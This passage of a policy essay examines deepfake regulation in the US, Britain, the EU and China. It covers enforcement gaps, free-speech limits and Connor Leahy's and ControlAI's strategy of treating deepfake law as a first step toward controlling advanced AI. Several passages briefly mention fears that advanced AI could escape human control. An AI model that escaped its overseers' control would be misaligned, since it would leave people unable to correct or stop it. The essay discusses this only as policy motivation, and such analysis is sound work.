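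The phrase "Wild West" was therefore partly accurate in 2023. It fit sexual deepfakes of adults in the 40 states without a specific law and political ads in federal elections, but not fraud or China. In February 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* reported that there was still no federal law targeting deepfakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act changed that 15 months later.

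Federal political advertising is still the largest gap in American rules on deepfakes. At a Senate hearing in September 2023, members agreed that some action was needed but split mostly along party lines over what the government should do, according to FedScoop's *Senate lawmakers see a need to legislate against deepfakes threatening elections*. A year later the FEC decided against new rules, saying that its existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate also covers AI. IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026) reports that two Democrats reintroduced a bill against deceptive AI campaign ads in July 2026.

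States have partly filled this gap. Curi and Deehan (2026), in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*, count 29 states with rules on AI in political ads. Massachusetts had none, because its Senate had not acted on bills from the House. In January 2026, a Republican candidate for governor there posted a fake radio ad with an AI imitation of Governor Maura Healey's voice. Nsimpasi uses this case to argue for regulation in *Synthetic Media, Real Harm*.

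### Missing law and missing enforcement

A victim may get no help because no law covers the harm, or because nobody enforces an existing law that does. The term "Wild West" describes both problems, although they need different remedies.

Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are testing the limits of American governance* gives one example of a gap in the law and one of a problem with enforcement. In Pennsylvania, prosecutors could not charge a police officer caught with AI-generated sexual images of minors because the state had no relevant law at the time. A new ban let them bring charges in a later, similar case. In Iowa, high school students circulated fake nudes of their classmates, and prosecutors struggled because the apps' developers were overseas and did not cooperate, a problem that another state law would do little to solve.

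Enforcement was also the problem with an investment scam in January 2024. More than 100 deepfake ads showing Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, ran on Facebook and may have reached 400,000 people. Fraud was already illegal in Britain, and the same group had been caught running a similar scam months earlier. Miotti and Wasil (2024) knew of no legal action against the group, yet in *Combatting deepfakes* they present the scam as a reason to outlaw deepfakes made for financial fraud. The scam better supports their other proposal, which would make companies cut off such groups.

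Existing laws sometimes work against deepfakes, but awkwardly. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which a school principal near Baltimore seemed to make racist and antisemitic insults about students and staff. The principal received death threats before investigators found that a disgruntled employee had made the recording with AI. The employee went to jail for four months for disturbing the operation of a school. Federal regulators fined the man behind the fake Biden call, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of every criminal charge.

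The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows how long enforcement can take even when a law is clear. When people used Grok to undress women in images around the end of 2025, publishing such images was already a federal crime, but the duty to remove them did not begin until May 2026. The act also places no duties on the developers of the models that make them.

No deepfake law does much to limit the liar's dividend, but courts can. In a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, Elon Musk's lawyers suggested that a recording of Musk praising the car's self-driving abilities might be a deepfake, since famous people are often targets. Farid quotes the judge, who refused to let celebrities avoid responsibility for their public statements in this way. The judge did not need a new statute to demand more than a general doubt about the recording.

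### Regulating deepfakes first

For some campaigners, deepfake law was also a step towards controlling much more dangerous systems. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, made this case in January 2024 in TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. He thought advanced AI might escape human control within five years. He wanted an international "compute cap", an agreement not to run AI experiments that use more than a certain amount of computing power. But he proposed starting with deepfakes, because almost everyone agrees they are bad.

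Leahy argued that both problems come from powerful technology spreading to people who can cause harm with it, while its makers bear none of the consequences. He thought punishing users was not enough. Societies punish people who produce, distribute and host child abuse images as well as those who view them, and he wanted the same for deepfakes. Anyone who developed, distributed or hosted a system that could make them would be liable for the damage. If politicians could establish that principle for deepfakes, they might be able to apply it to advanced AI.

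Miotti and Wasil turned this into a detailed proposal for ControlAI, a campaign group. They describe a supply chain that starts with a few developers, model providers and cloud computing companies and ends with billions of possible users. Their plan has a part for each:

- Making or spreading a deepfake would be a crime, and victims could sue.
- Developers would be liable for negligence unless they took reasonable steps to stop their models from making deepfakes. They would have to show that users could not easily get round the safeguards, and guarantee that their training data contained no illegal material.
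- Model providers and cloud companies would have to monitor use and cut off abusers, much as banks must verify customers and watch for money laundering.

They were open about their wider aim. They call deepfakes one of the first clear cases of rapid AI progress threatening society, and say that deepfake laws could establish safeguards against later threats. The previous year, they had written papers on extinction risk and a global compute cap.

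An open letter the following month, "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain", took its title from a ControlAI policy post. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised it. Tong, in *‘AI Godfather’, Others Urge More Deepfake Regulation in Open Letter*, summarises its three demands: make deepfake child pornography fully criminal, punish people who knowingly create or help spread harmful deepfakes, and require AI companies to stop their products from making them. More than 400 people had signed by the morning of Tong's report, and Bloomberg Government counted over 850 two days later.

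The signatories included two former presidents of Estonia, researchers from Google DeepMind and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe. The parallel Campaign to Ban Deepfakes brought in the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and women's rights organisations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes*. This supports Leahy's claim that deepfakes unite people who disagree about extinction. It also means their support wouldn't automatically carry over to a compute cap.

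The campaign's figures need some care. Miotti and Wasil say that deepfake fraud rose by 3,000% in a year, citing a company that sells identity checks. They also say that sexual deepfakes rose by over 400% between 2022 and 2023, while *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) gives a rise of 464% in pornographic deepfakes since 2019. If both refer to the same rise, one of the starting dates is wrong, and the yearly growth is much higher if the correct date is 2022.

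### What liability would do to open models and speech

Farid's testimony contains a good argument for holding developers responsible, which is that under voluntary rules, the least careful developer determines how much protection the public has. Google at first withheld its image generator, and OpenAI limited its own to a few thousand users and banned nudity and identifiable people. Then Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, without safeguards, which made the other companies' caution largely irrelevant.

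But the remedy would most affect open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A developer can't monitor or recall those copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Miotti and Wasil want providers to offer access only through an online service, so that providers can withdraw it. For image and voice models, this would be close to a ban on open release, and it would hurt researchers, small companies and people who want to keep their data on their own computers. It would also give the largest companies more control, which Yen warns about in the feudal comparison.

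The ban would also come too late for existing tools, because copies of older models remain on private computers. Miotti and Wasil therefore can't be right that, under their plan, malicious users could only reach deepfake technology through monitored services. They acknowledge elsewhere that nobody can withdraw downloaded software.

Leahy answered that the law doesn't have to catch everyone, because the threat of punishment changes what developers decide to release. In an invented example, a face-swapping app earns $200,000 a year, and losing a lawsuit would cost its owner $5 million. If the yearly chance of losing is 2%, the expected cost is $100,000 and the app is still profitable. At 5%, the expected cost is $250,000, and the owner should add safeguards or close. Liability could therefore discourage established companies even if most cases went unpunished. But it would hardly affect an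 anonymous developer in a country that ignores foreign courts, which was the difficulty in Iowa.

Free speech protections make political deepfakes harder to regulate than sexual ones. Miotti and Wasil point out that American law already limits defamation and copyright infringement, with exceptions for parody and fair use. But the precedents they cite include *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, in which the Supreme Court protected a crude parody of a public figure, and California's experience shows how little room such cases leave for regulation. The New York State Bar Association recounts that in July 2024 Musk reposted a Kamala Harris campaign ad edited to include a fake version of her voice. Governor Newsom signed laws against deceptive election deepfakes that September. The video's maker sued, calling the video parody, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down one law on free-speech grounds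 and another because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post.

California's legislators were trying again a year after that ruling. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes an ad in which Newsom operates a robotic party machine that picks his successor. Nobody would think the machine was real, so the ad is closer to a cartoon than a forgery. A law that covered it would restrict ordinary satire, but much of what campaigns now make would fall outside a law limited to realistic deception.

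Miotti and Wasil define a deepfake as something a reasonable person would mistake for real, which is a problem even for sexual images. Read strictly, the definition could exclude a pornographic fake that opens with a notice saying that AI made it, although they accept that such a fake still harms the woman in it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act raises a similar question because its definition of a digital forgery also depends on whether a reasonable person could tell the image from a real one.

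### Symbolic laws, and the harm people fear most

Leahy worried about laws that have "symbolic value" but don't do anything. Labelling duties are the most obvious candidate. Miotti and Wasil cite Harvard research concluding that a determined attacker can remove any robust watermark, a hidden signal identifying AI output. In August 2026 Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a critic of regulation, attacked the EU's labelling rules after Anthropic explained how it marks its models' text. He argued that the threat behind the rules never really materialised and that the burden will fall mostly on people who use AI properly. A campaigner for strict law and a critic of regulation therefore agree that labels do little to stop malicious users. Labels may still help with careless users, and with images made in good faith but shared without context.

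A deeper problem for Leahy's strategy is that the rules that work best for one danger work badly for the other. Requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would help governments find anyone training a very large model, since that takes an enormous amount of rented computing. But people can make deepfakes on a home computer, so the rule would miss many of its supposed targets. Taking down images quickly helps victims of deepfakes but does nothing about an AI system that escapes control. Developer liability is the best candidate for a rule that serves both purposes, but it relies on compensation, which would be impossible if a catastrophe left no one to pay or receive it.

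Advocates also take a political risk when they justify a law by citing one harm but mainly fear another. Voters and legislators might feel misled if they learned that a bill about sexual images was meant to prepare for a cap on AI research. Leahy avoided this by explaining the strategy in a magazine interview, though ordinary supporters of a petition against deepfakes may not have read it.

### Whether deepfake laws led to wider ones

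China offers the clearest case of synthetic-media rules leading to broader AI rules. Seven months after its synthetic-media rules took effect, China introduced rules for generative AI that rely on the earlier ones for labelling. However, both sets of rules mostly concerned controlling information rather than AI that escapes human control, and China had planned a series of AI regulations anyway.

Europe went in the opposite direction. The EU passed its general AI Act in 2024 and added the ban on nudification apps two years later, after the Grok images. The ban is closer to Leahy's idea than the TAKE IT DOWN Act is, because it targets the tools as well as the people who publish the images.

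In the United States, Congress has kept focusing on platforms and on people who make or share deepfakes. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the creators of sexual deepfakes, though suing is of limited use when the creator is anonymous. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Neither bill would require cloud companies to check their customers. In California, Newsom vetoed the first catastrophic-risk bill in the same month he signed the deepfake laws. Its successor, SB 53, doesn't include the supply-chain liability that Leahy wanted.

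ControlAI's own record is mixed. Its *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that between December 2023 and June 2024 the group persuaded 64 British legislators to back its policy, along with a coalition of organisations mostly from outside the field of AI risk. Since March 2025 its main campaign has been about superintelligence, AI more capable than all of humanity combined. The contacts from the first campaign may have helped with the second. A simple test would be to check whether the 64 legislators later supported limits on superintelligence more often than similar legislators whom the group had never approached about deepfakes.

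The best evidence that deepfake laws helped broader AI laws comes from the dispute over whether the federal government should override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. At a Senate hearing on deepfakes that month, Public Citizen, a consumer group, urged senators to regulate deepfakes and reject AI deregulation. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who chaired the hearing, objected that the ban would endanger a Tennessee law protecting musicians from voice cloning. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Many senators had other reasons, including states' rights, but deepfake laws gave conservatives a concrete example of state AI regulation worth keeping. California and New York passed their catastrophic-risk laws within six months of the vote.

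Supporters of a single national rule also have a reasonable argument. A company that serves the whole country may face dozens of different definitions of a deepfake, and a small one can't afford a lawyer for each. But Congress would have to write that national rule, and the 2025 proposal would have blocked most state laws without replacing them with anything comparable. "Wild West" would then have been a more accurate description than it was in 2023.

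In December 2025 President Trump turned to an executive order, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a national law overriding them. The order said the draft should leave state child-safety laws alone. That exception would protect bans on AI-made child abuse images, but not SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Leahy hoped that popular rules on deepfakes would make stricter rules on advanced AI easier to pass, but the deepfake rules can also make it easier for politicians to keep what is popular and drop the rest.
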